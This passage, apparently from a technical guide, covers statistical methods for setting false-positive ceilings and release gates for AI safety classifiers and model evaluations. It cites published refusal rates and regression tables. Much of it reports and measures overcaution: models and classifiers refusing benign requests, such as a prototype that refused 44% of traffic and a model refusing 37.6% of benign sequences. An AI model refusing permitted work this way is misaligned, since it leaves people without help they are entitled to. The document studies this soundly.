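Most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even when its false-positive rate is low. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A million requests would include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The classifier would catch 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly flag about 5,000 of the harmless ones. So 95 of its 5,095 or so flags would be correct, a precision of just under 2%.

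With π for the share of requests that are harmful, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate,

precision = πR ÷ [πR + (1 − π)F]

Better recall would barely improve precision here. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful requests would still have a precision of 2%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500.

If a flag only causes a refusal, a precision of 2% may be acceptable, since 99.5% of harmless requests still get an answer. The same precision is much worse if people review every flag. At two minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 170 hours to find the 95 real cases. If they also wrongly confirmed 1% of the false flags, and the developer reported every confirmed case to the authorities, it would report about 50 innocent people along with at most 95 who had made harmful requests.

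A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs overstates the precision a classifier will have when harmful inputs are rare. Bista and colleagues tested BERT, an older and smaller language model that they had trained to recognise phishing and spam, on a set in which about half the emails were bad. Its precision was 99.2%, but fell to 70.7% with the same threshold when they simulated an inbox with 2% bad emails. A slightly stricter threshold lowered the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 0.6% and raised precision to 77.6%. This avoided 25 needless reviews per 10,000 emails and lowered recall by only 0.1 percentage points.

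### Several classifiers at once

A developer may run a separate classifier for each category of harm, and a request gets through only if none of them flags it. If ten classifiers each have a false-positive rate of 0.5% and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%, of harmless requests. The total could range from 0.5%, if they all made the same mistakes, to 5%, if their mistakes never overlapped. Classifiers trained on similar data probably share some errors, so the true figure usually lies between those limits.

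To keep the total at 0.5% with independent errors, each classifier would need a rate of about 0.05%. The simplest safeguard is to set the ceiling for the whole system and measure the system's overall rate. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* with two filters that Anthropic built to block information about chemical weapons, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. They tried combinations of the two thresholds and measured false positives for the full system, including the model's own refusals.

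### From scores to a threshold

To choose an operating threshold, a developer runs the classifier on examples already labelled harmful or harmless and compares the two score distributions. These nearly always overlap, so choosing a threshold means balancing false alarms against missed harm. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold.

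Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, use a simple simulated case. The scores of one class follow a normal distribution around 0 and those of the other a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the first class is harmless and the second harmful, the available trade-offs include these:

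| Threshold | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 36% | 95% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% |
| 2.58 | 0.5% | 28% |

No threshold gives this classifier both 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate, and moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. The distance between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations, is 2. Meeting both limits would require a distance of about 4.2 (1.645 + 2.576). Gupta and Tanwisuth used this measure, called d′, for refusals.

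### A limit that holds with a stated probability

Choosing the lowest threshold at which the classifier flags no more than 0.5% of a sample of harmless requests often fails to keep the true rate within that ceiling, because the true rate is about as likely to be above the sample's rate as below it. Tong and colleagues tested this method with a 5% limit on 1,000 data sets drawn from their simulated case. Only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several portions of the data, was no better.

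Neyman-Pearson classification aims for the highest recall subject to a false-positive limit that holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. Call the limit α and the accepted chance of exceeding it δ. The procedure that Tong and colleagues propose works with any classifier that produces a score:

1. Set aside n harmless examples that played no part in training.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
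3. Place the threshold at the k-th score, where k is the smallest rank for which Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j) ≤ δ.

The sum is the chance that a threshold at rank k has an actual false-positive rate above α. A lower threshold catches more harm, so the smallest acceptable rank gives the best recall.

In the running example, α is 0.5%, δ is 5%, and the developer has 10,000 harmless requests. The rule sets k at 9,962, so only 38 requests may score above the threshold, compared with 50 under the obvious method. To support its guarantee, the procedure needs at least log δ ÷ log(1 − α) harmless examples, which is 598 for these limits. With exactly 598, the threshold is the highest score in the sample.

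The method does not guarantee any level of recall, which can be very low if the two classes' scores overlap heavily. A developer who cares more about missed harm can swap the classes and hold out harmful examples to guarantee recall instead. Tong and colleagues mostly have such cases in mind, such as a cancer patient wrongly declared healthy.

### A limit that holds on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer an alternative with a weaker guarantee. Their method covers any bounded measure of error that can only fall as a setting becomes more cautious. For false positives, it picks the lowest threshold at which

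(harmless examples flagged + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 stands for the next request, which the method counts as a false positive. With 10,000 examples and a limit of 0.5%, the classifier may flag at most 49 of them. The method guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 0.5% on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, but the true rate may well be higher for the one sample actually drawn.

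| Method | Flags allowed in 10,000 harmless examples | Chance that the true rate exceeds 0.5% | Smallest usable sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample rate at the limit | 50 | about 54% | any |
| Conformal risk control | 49 | about 48% | 199 |
| Neyman-Pearson, 95% | 38 | just under 5% | 598 |

(The chances assume that requests are independent and that no two have exactly the same score.)

A developer typically sets a threshold once, from one sample, and uses it for months. A guarantee that holds only on average across possible samples is little help if that sample produces a threshold with too many false positives. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares average guarantees with high-probability ones and suggests the latter when a single violation would be serious and there are enough examples. By that standard, suspensions and reports to the authorities need the Neyman-Pearson rule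 or something like it. Control on average is probably enough for a log entry or a mild warning.

### What the guarantees assume

The Neyman-Pearson rule assumes that harmless requests are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Conformal risk control makes the slightly weaker assumption that the examples and the next request are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Neither assumption holds if the sample comes from easy test prompts and the system then serves real users, or if traffic changes after release. Bista and colleagues show that the false-positive rate may then be as high as α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of harmless requests in the sample and in use (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event). A shift of one percentage point could therefore raise a 0.5% rate to 1.5%.

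Wrong labels are also a problem, because harmful requests in the harmless sample tend to have high scores and push the threshold up. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the ordinary Neyman-Pearson rule then becomes too cautious, and gives a corrected version that picks a lower threshold. When the ceiling is strict, even a few errors can have this effect. In the running example, twenty mislabelled requests with high scores would use up more than half of the 38 flags allowed.

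Conformal risk control also requires that raising the threshold never makes the error worse. The false-positive rate meets this condition because a higher threshold can only remove flags. The share of flags that are false doesn't meet it, because a higher threshold can remove true flags and leave the false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, their basic method can exceed its error limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method by requiring stability instead, which means roughly that adding one example shouldn't change the result much.

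Neither method can help much when a classifier's scores are coarse. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing, and each model gave only ten or eleven distinct values. The team then compared a conformal threshold, set on 2,000 legitimate emails, with an ordinary threshold tuned on a validation set. The target for both was a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

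| Model | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: false positives, recall | Conformal threshold: false positives, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

When hundreds of emails share a score, the threshold must include all of them or none. For GPT-4o, the conformal rule had to stop at a false-positive rate of 0.1% because the next lower threshold would have exceeded the limit, and this sharply reduced recall. In a separate test with some randomness in GPT-4o's answers, averaging three runs produced 105 distinct scores. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, recall was 73.2% with the averaged scores, compared with 28.5% for a single run.

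The comparison probably makes the conformal method look better than it is. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance alone to turn a 1% target into 4%, so the ordinary method may have missed the target because it handled tied scores badly. The emails also came from public collections that a simple program could tell apart 97.7% of the time, which may have made phishing easier to spot than in a real inbox.

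### GitHub's reverse arrangement

GitHub designed its filter for secret-scanning alerts, described earlier, to reduce false positives while keeping recall acceptable. Each version also had to be fast, cheap and reliable enough to run.

GitHub published neither the recall limit nor the recall that the filter achieved, so outsiders can't tell how much recall the filter lost in reducing false positives by 95% on the offline test set. If the test set held 1,000 real keys, each percentage point of recall lost would mean ten more suppressed alerts for exposed keys. The 95% reduction also doesn't give a false-positive rate, because the number of false alarms left depends on how many there were to begin with.

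GitHub also found that its production records were poor labels. Developers may dismiss an alert because it is a false alarm, but also because they have already replaced the key, accepted the risk or want to unblock their work. A team that counted every dismissal as a false positive would train its filter to suppress some real secrets, and its measured false-positive rate would look better for it. GitHub had people check the important and ambiguous cases, and it treated the offline result only as a reason to start a live experiment.

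### Published refusal rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports how often six models refused benign requests on sensitive subjects. The requests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran them once without a system prompt and once with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer service. Two of the models weren't available on claude.ai.

| Model | Refused, no system prompt | Refused, claude.ai prompt |
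|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.01% | – |

With the claude.ai prompt, Sonnet 5's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 96.65% to 99.20%, which eliminated about three-quarters of its failures. It also refused 2.6 times as many benign requests. With or without the prompt, Sonnet 5 would exceed the running example's 0.5% ceiling, though the tests differ. These rates come from one card because Anthropic revises its test sets between releases.

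Some benign requests are much harder to recognise as benign. Anthropic also tested its models as coding agents on 61 malicious cyber requests and 61 legitimate but sensitive ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, and ran each request ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests, up from 76.60% for Sonnet 4.6, but it failed to help with 8.45% of the legitimate ones, up from 2.67%. With 61 prompts in each set, one that the model always refuses adds 1.6 points, so these percentages are less precise than two decimal places suggest.

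A model can refuse more malicious requests without refusing more legitimate ones. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of the malicious requests, nearly as many as Sonnet 5, and failed on 0.36% of the legitimate ones. Mythos Preview refused 0.01% of benign requests on the general test but failed on 10.84% of the legitimate requests in this one.

*BioFirewall* (2026) reports an even wider gap between models in screening biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the benign sequences and Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, although they refused similar shares of the toxins (82.8% and 76.4%). Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged no benign sequences as hazardous, but only because it let every toxin through. Sonnet 5's false-positive rate also depends on how refusals are scored. It is at least 37.6% if refusals count as flags, but an evaluator could instead exclude them from both the numerator and the denominator.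 A ceiling should count refusals of benign sequences, because a user with a harmless sequence gets no help either way.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on claude.ai. They had built it to resist misuse and accepted a refusal rate that would make a commercial product useless. For the next version, they generated training data from a longer description of permitted content and reset the thresholds. This version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also blocked over 95% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 14% for the model alone.

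That version covered only chemical weapons. When the team used the same method with rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. A low rate for one set of rules therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate for a broader set.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the successor, measured over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers run on live requests but their verdicts don't affect users. The paper compares this rate with the earlier 0.38%, but the apparent fall of almost nine-tenths is not a like-for-like comparison. The older figure is an increase in refusals per conversation, the newer one is a share of queries, and the two systems had different rules.

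The paper's own comparison of four systems is a better guide:

| System | Production queries refused |
|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads input and output together | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% |
| Final production version | 0.050% |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third from the previous generation, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic had good reasons to prefer the final version, which was far cheaper to run and did better in adversarial testing.

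The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals as well as wrong ones. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much above the overall refusal rate. A developer can therefore check a ceiling on real traffic without labelling any of it. If the overall rate is within the ceiling, the false-positive rate almost certainly is too.

### Hard prompts and separate ceilings

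A ceiling is easy to meet if most of the harmless test prompts are ones no system would refuse. Suppose 9,900 of the running example's 10,000 harmless requests are about things like recipes and holiday plans, and the other 100 are about things like medication doses and household chemicals. A candidate that refuses 45 of those 100 has an overall rate of 0.45% and passes, even though it is unreliable for anyone with that kind of question.

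A filter's measured false-positive rate can depend heavily on which harmless prompts are used to test it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested safety filters on harmful prompts, ordinary harmless prompts and harmless prompts written to be difficult. One text filter blocked harmful prompts 87 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless ones, but only 22 points more often than difficult ones. The harmful prompts were the same in both comparisons, so the filter's false-positive rate was 65 points higher on the difficult set. For a second filter, the difference was nine points. If the only harmless prompts tested had been the ordinary ones, the first filter would have looked slightly better than the second.

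A ceiling on difficult prompts has to be looser, since no current system judges them all correctly. Sharma and colleagues set three limits. Their classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most five points on the harder OR-Bench prompts. On single-turn WildChat requests, the false-positive rate could not exceed 5%. Of the thresholds that met all three limits, they chose those that caught the most harm. The 0.5-point limit keeps the system usable for most people, and the OR-Bench limit gives some protection to those who ask about sensitive subjects for good reasons.

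Each category needs its own ceiling because false refusals are concentrated in a few categories. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 refused 0.63% of benign requests about child safety, 0.15% about suicide and self-harm, 0.09% about disordered eating and none of 300 about elections. Anthropic attributes most of the increase in false refusals over Sonnet 4.6 to questions about explosives, where the model was sometimes too cautious about safety procedures and regulation. On claude.ai, the child-safety rate was 1.35%, and the model was cautious with requests about content moderation, so the people it refused may well have been trying to protect children.

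Each language needs its own ceiling too, as Opus 4.6's higher refusal rate in Hindi suggests. If a test has equal numbers of benign requests in seven languages, a system that refuses 0.4% of them in six languages and 1.1% in the seventh has an average refusal rate of 0.5%. It would meet a 0.5% ceiling even though speakers of the seventh language are refused at more than twice that rate.

Separate ceilings, like separate floors, need a lot of data. Supporting a 0.5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 598 harmless examples, with none flagged by the classifier, so ten categories in seven languages would take 41,860. A developer who can't collect that many could set a looser ceiling for each combination of category and language, such as 2%, which needs 149 examples, and keep the 0.5% limit for the total. The looser ceilings would still catch a language or category in which the system refuses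 several times as often as it should.

### When no threshold meets both limits

Sometimes every threshold that meets the floor exceeds the ceiling, as with the overlapping scores above. The most direct remedy is a classifier that separates the two groups better. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data generally caught more harm at the same false-positive rate. Specifying what the classifier should permit, as well as what it should block, also helped.

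Combining two classifiers can help if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues' final system combines a probe, which is a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and takes very little compute, with a separate language model. For doubtful exchanges, the system applies one threshold to a weighted average of their two scores. Because it doesn't refuse every time either classifier flags an exchange, false positives don't accumulate as they do with ten independent classifiers.

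That system has two stages, which also allows a higher false-positive ceiling for the first. The probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and only 0.05% ends in a refusal. A false positive by the probe uses some computing time, but the user never notices it. Suppose a first stage has 99% recall and wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, and a second stage then flags 96% of the harmful requests that reach it and 8% of the harmless ones. Together they achieve 95.04% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate, which meets both limits of the running example, although neither stage meets the 0.5% ceiling alone. The developer must measure the second stage on requests that the first has flagged, because those are harder to classify than average.

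A milder response to a flag can justify a higher ceiling. The system might answer the safe part of a request or ask what the user intends. Sonnet 5 tended to ask this earlier in cybersecurity conversations than Sonnet 4.6 did. The developer can also exempt vetted professionals from a filter. Anthropic controls access to such exemptions from its chemical and biological classifiers. Exemptions help only people who know about them and can prove who they are, so they do little for a student with an ordinary chemistry question.

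## Deciding whether a category has passed

A score on 400 prompts is an estimate, because another 400 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different score, a variation called sampling error. If the running example's candidate truly responds safely to 94% of self-harm prompts, one point below the floor, it would still score 95% or better in about 23% of such tests. A candidate whose true rate is exactly 95% would miss the floor in 44% of them. A developer who wants evidence that the true rate meets the floor must therefore require a score above 95%, and can use the binomial distribution to calculate how far above.

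### The score that demonstrates a floor

The calculation starts by supposing that the candidate is right at the floor, so that each response has a 5% chance of being unsafe. On 400 prompts it would then average 20 failures. The chance of c failures or fewer is

P(X ≤ c) = Σ (from x = 0 to c) C(400, x) × 0.05^x × 0.95^(400−x)

The developer looks for the largest c at which this chance is no more than 5%.

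| Unsafe responses | Score | Chance of so few if the true rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 56% |
| 13 | 96.75% | 6.1% |
| 12 | 97% | 3.6% |

A category passes if at most 12 of its 400 responses are unsafe. A candidate whose true rate of safe responses is exactly 95% would pass at most 5% of the time, and one with a lower rate would pass even less often, so the test wrongly passes a bad category at most 5% of the time.

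A confidence bound gives the same result. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) method is one of two that *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses to compute intervals for pass-or-fail scores. The one-sided lower bound is 95.2% with 388 safe responses and 94.9% with 387. A developer who uses the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval needs 389, so the gate should specify which bound to use. For the 0.5% ceiling, the same method gives the same limit as the Neyman-Pearson rule, 38 refusals in 10,000.

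Good candidates often fail a test this strict. A candidate with a true rate of 97% has a 57.6% chance of 12 failures or fewer, so it fails the test about four times in ten. If all ten categories have a true rate of 97% and their errors are independent, the candidate passes the whole gate with probability 0.576^10, or 0.4%. To pass all ten about four times in five, it needs a true rate of roughly 98.3% in every category. Alternatively, with a larger test of about 1,300 prompts per category, a 97% candidate would pass all ten more than three times in four.

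### When the test finds no failures

A clean result also has a margin of error. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 400 prompts the limit is about 0.75%, so a category with a perfect score could still produce about 7,500 unsafe responses per million prompts like those in the test.

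The rule also shows when a test is too small to demonstrate that a category meets its floor. Demonstrating a 95% floor takes at least 59 prompts, and with only 59, every response must be safe. A perfect score on 28 prompts, the size of each cell in the 140-cell version of the example, demonstrates only 89.9%.

The bootstrap, a common method for estimating uncertainty, can make a result look more certain than it is. It draws new samples, with replacement, from the existing results. If all 400 responses are safe, every new sample is also perfect, so the simplest kind of bootstrap gives an interval from 100% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 test items. It recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate at that size.

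### No significant regression, or no worse than the margin

A relative limit compares the candidate with a baseline whose score is also an estimate. Let D be the candidate's true safe-response rate minus the baseline's, and let ε be the non-inferiority margin, the largest drop in that rate the developer agreed in advance to tolerate. Two common tests sound alike but treat uncertainty in opposite ways.

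A regression test has these hypotheses:

- null hypothesis: D ≥ 0 (the candidate is no worse)
- alternative: D < 0 (the candidate is worse)

The developer releases the candidate unless the data reject the null hypothesis. A non-inferiority test, which *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out for two models scored on the same data, has these:

- null hypothesis: D ≤ −ε (the candidate is worse by at least the margin)
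- alternative: D > −ε (any loss is smaller than the margin)

In a non-inferiority test, the developer releases the candidate only if the data reject the null hypothesis. The team that wants the release therefore has to prove that the harm is tolerable, whereas in a regression test anyone who wants to stop the release has to prove harm.

A small test provides little evidence either way, so it favours release under the first rule and blocks it under the second. The table below gives the chance of release for two hypothetical candidates when the baseline's true rate is 97%, the margin is one percentage point and both tests use a 5% significance level. It assumes separate prompts for each model and uses the normal approximation, which is rough at 40 prompts.

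| Prompts per model | 5 points worse, regression test | 5 points worse, non-inferiority test | Equally good, regression test | Equally good, non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% | 0.7% | 95% | 8% |
| 400 | 7% | under 0.1% | 95% | 21% |
| 4,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 95% | 84% |

With 40 prompts, a much worse candidate passes the regression test three times in four. A team that wants to ship has no reason to add prompts, because a larger test can only make the regression more likely to be found. The non-inferiority test gives the team a reason to add them, because a candidate as good as the baseline is more likely to pass a larger test. But even with 400 prompts, four out of five such candidates fail.

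Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, write both rules with the same margin. If D̂ is the measured difference, σ its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) and z a constant such as 1.645, then

- "no detected harm" releases the candidate if D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε;
- non-inferiority releases it if D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε.

The two conditions differ only in the sign in front of zσ. More noise makes σ larger, which makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

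In one simulation, a candidate improved on 31 categories and lost 2.2 points on the last, where the margin was two points. Each category had 512 test examples. The candidate passed the no-detected-harm rule in 99.7% of trials, a rule that only checked whether the measured loss was within the margin in about 41%, and an exact non-inferiority test in 2.6%. The loss exceeded the margin by just 0.2 points, which is hard for any test to detect, but the no-detected-harm rule provided almost no check against it.

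*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) provides some evidence from real data, though it studied updates to conventional prediction models, not chatbots. On 11 new datasets, when a rule accepted every update with a measured gain, 19.1% of the accepted updates turned out to be no improvement on fresh data. A stricter gate reduced that share to 1.1%. It used separate data to choose an update and to judge it, and accepted the update only if the lower bound on its gain exceeded a margin. This gate requires a demonstrated improvement, which is a stricter standard than non-inferiority. Small gains were the least reliable. Across five collections of tasks, 38% to 64% of the accepted gains of half a point or less were false.

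A gate that requires proof can block every update. Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on small networks that read handwritten digits. With only 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a margin of three points, every proposed update failed, including those with better average accuracy than the network already in use. They tested no language models, so it remains unclear whether a developer could feasibly test enough prompts to certify an ordinary chatbot update this way.

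### GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4 Thinking

OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's safety results like those of a regression test. The scores below are the share of responses without disallowed output on its Production Benchmarks, the deliberately difficult conversations described earlier.

| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.971 | 0.979 | +0.8 |
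| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.000 | 0.993 | −0.7 |
| Harassment | 0.790 | 0.822 | +3.2 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | −7.5 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | −7.5 |
| Self-harm (standard) | 0.987 | 0.959 | −2.8 |
| Violence | 0.831 | 0.846 | +1.5 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.941 | −2.5 |

Six of the nine scores fell. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 performs on par with GPT-5.4 Thinking and added that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant." It didn't name the categories with significant regressions, and it gave no prompt counts with the table, so readers can't work out which ones they are.

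Whether the fall in the extremism score is statistically significant depends on the number of prompts, which OpenAI left out. Suppose each model faced 40 prompts, so that GPT-5.4 Thinking had no failures and GPT-5.5 had three. If the two models were equally good, the probability that all three failures would be GPT-5.5's is C(40, 3) ÷ C(80, 3), or 12%. Fisher's exact test also counts the equally uneven result in the other direction, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.24, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. With 80 prompts per model, the same scores would mean six failures against none, and the difference would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.03.

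Even with a large sample, GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 1.000 would not prove that its true success rate is 100%. A perfect score on 40 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7.2%.

The rise in the harassment score needs the same caution. If each model had been tested on 400 prompts, a rise from 0.790 to 0.822 would have a p-value of about 0.25, so it could easily be noise. A developer who dismisses the falls as insignificant has to apply the same test to the rises.

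OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists statistically significant improvements over GPT-5.2 Thinking in nonviolent illicit behaviour and self-harm. Those improvements were 0.7 and 2.6 points on the scores printed in GPT-5.5's card. GPT-5.5 then lost 0.7 and 2.8 points in the same categories. If OpenAI used tests of the same size both times, the losses were probably significant too. This inference is uncertain because OpenAI says that scores for older models can vary slightly from one card to the next.

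OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's hate score of 0.868 and found that the low result came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. These requests don't violate its policies. GPT-5.5 presumably translated more of the text than its predecessor did, so the apparent regression may partly reflect less over-refusal. OpenAI left the score in the table with a footnote and gave no corrected score.

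The explanation is plausible, and investigating a surprising result is good practice. But developers tend to look harder at bad scores than at good ones, so they can find safe responses marked as failures and miss unsafe responses marked as passes in the categories that look fine. A fair correction would remove the translation requests for both models, regrade the rest and publish the new scores. The extremism score fell by just as much as the hate score, and the card contains no explanation for that drop.

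### Testing many categories

A gate with ten regression tests will often flag a regression that isn't there. If the candidate is exactly as good as the baseline, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With the nine categories in OpenAI's table, it is about 37%.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Ten tests at 0.5% each have a combined false-alarm rate of about 4.9%. But the correction also makes real regressions harder to detect. In the earlier example with 400 prompts per model, an uncorrected regression test missed a five-point loss 7% of the time. With the correction, it would miss the same loss 29% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where the no-detected-harm rule released the harmful candidate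 92.7% of the time with one category and 99.7% with 32. The harmful category was the same in both cases, but the rule required stronger evidence of harm when there were more categories to check.

A gate that requires the candidate to pass a test in every category doesn't need a correction for multiple tests. Suppose there are ten categories, each tested at the 5% level, and the candidate's true performance on self-harm is below the floor. Its chance of passing the self-harm test is at most 5%, and having to pass the other nine can't raise its chance of release. This argument, known as an intersection-union test, holds even when errors in different categories are related, and it covers non-inferiority margins as well as absolute floors.

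Applying the correction anyway would only block good releases. At the 0.5% level, passing a category takes 391 safe responses out of 400 instead of 388, and a candidate with a true safe-response rate of 97% would pass a single category only 24% of the time.

The exemption applies to one candidate, chosen before the test. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed, the uncorrected rule shipped a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. (Repeated use of one test set causes related trouble over a longer period.)

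Requiring a system to demonstrate that it meets every floor will sometimes block one that does meet them all, and adding categories makes these false blocks more likely. A developer with a limited budget can pay for large tests in the categories where a false pass would do the most damage, and accept weaker evidence elsewhere. It should report that weaker evidence as "scored above 95%", not "demonstrated to be above 95%".

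### The same prompts for both models

A developer can get more out of a limited number of prompts by giving the same ones to both models. Some prompts are hard for any model, and a paired comparison keeps that shared difficulty from blurring the difference between the two. Suppose the 400 self-harm prompts produce these results:

| | Candidate safe | Candidate unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline safe | 380 | 12 |
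| Baseline unsafe | 2 | 6 |

The baseline scores 98% and the candidate 95.5%. If the developer ignores the pairing and compares 8 failures with 18, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.07.

McNemar's test uses only the 14 prompts on which the models differ. If the models were equally safe, each of these prompts would be as likely to favour one model as the other. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models for Yiddish, describes the exact version of the test, in which the count on one side follows a binomial distribution with a probability of one half. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is then 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2^14, or 0.013. This is fairly strong evidence of a regression, whereas the result was ambiguous without pairing.

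A common shortcut is χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c), where b and c are the two counts of prompts on which the models' results differ. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used it to compare ten safety filters on the same 1,445 prompts, correcting for the 45 pairwise comparisons. The shortcut is unreliable when results differ on few prompts, so *evalci* uses the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25. This will often be the case for safety gates, since both models handle most prompts safely.

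McNemar's test is still a test for regression, so a large p-value doesn't demonstrate non-inferiority. To demonstrate that, the developer needs a confidence bound on the paired difference. With n prompts, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n, which is 0.93 points in the example. The candidate's measured loss is 2.5 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true loss is about 4.0 points. The candidate therefore fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point, or even three.

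Pairing also makes a good candidate more likely to demonstrate non-inferiority. In the earlier table, a candidate equal to a 97% baseline had a 21% chance of doing so with 400 separate prompts per model. If both models are tested on the same 400 prompts and their results differ on only 2% of them, the chance rises to about 41%.

For classifiers, a paired comparison can sometimes show that a category has passed without any human labels. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses the fact that two classifiers with the same verdict on an input are either both right or both wrong. If the candidate and baseline disagree on 0.2% of inputs, the candidate's error rate can't be more than 0.2 points higher, whatever the true labels are. With a margin of 0.5 points, the developer only has to show that the two disagree on at most 0.5% of inputs. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless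 updates passed this way without any labels. When labels were needed, labelling only a sample of the disagreements took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling inputs at random.

Balachandran explicitly excludes free text graded by a judge from the guarantee. Two chat models almost never write identical answers, so a judge would still have to decide whether both answers are safe, which the shortcut was supposed to avoid. The shortcut suits a retrained or compressed safety classifier much better than a new assistant.

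### Repeated answers to one prompt

A prompt that gets a refusal on one run can get a harmful answer on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are). A grader labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model.

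Changing the temperature accounts for some of the changes in labels. With the temperature fixed at its highest setting, labels changed across the five seeds for 13% to 24% of prompts. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model should give the same answer each time, they changed for 5% to 12%, because of small numerical differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the grader. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label on a single answer at the highest temperature matched the verdict from repeated sampling 90.3% of the time. These are small models, and labels for larger ones may well change less often.

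Larsen rated 89% of copyright prompts as unstable but none of the 15 about self-harm. A developer can therefore save money by running a pilot and repeating prompts only in the categories where answers vary. The test should use the same temperature setting that users will get.

Repeated answers are no substitute for more prompts. For n prompts with m answers each, the variance of the category's score is

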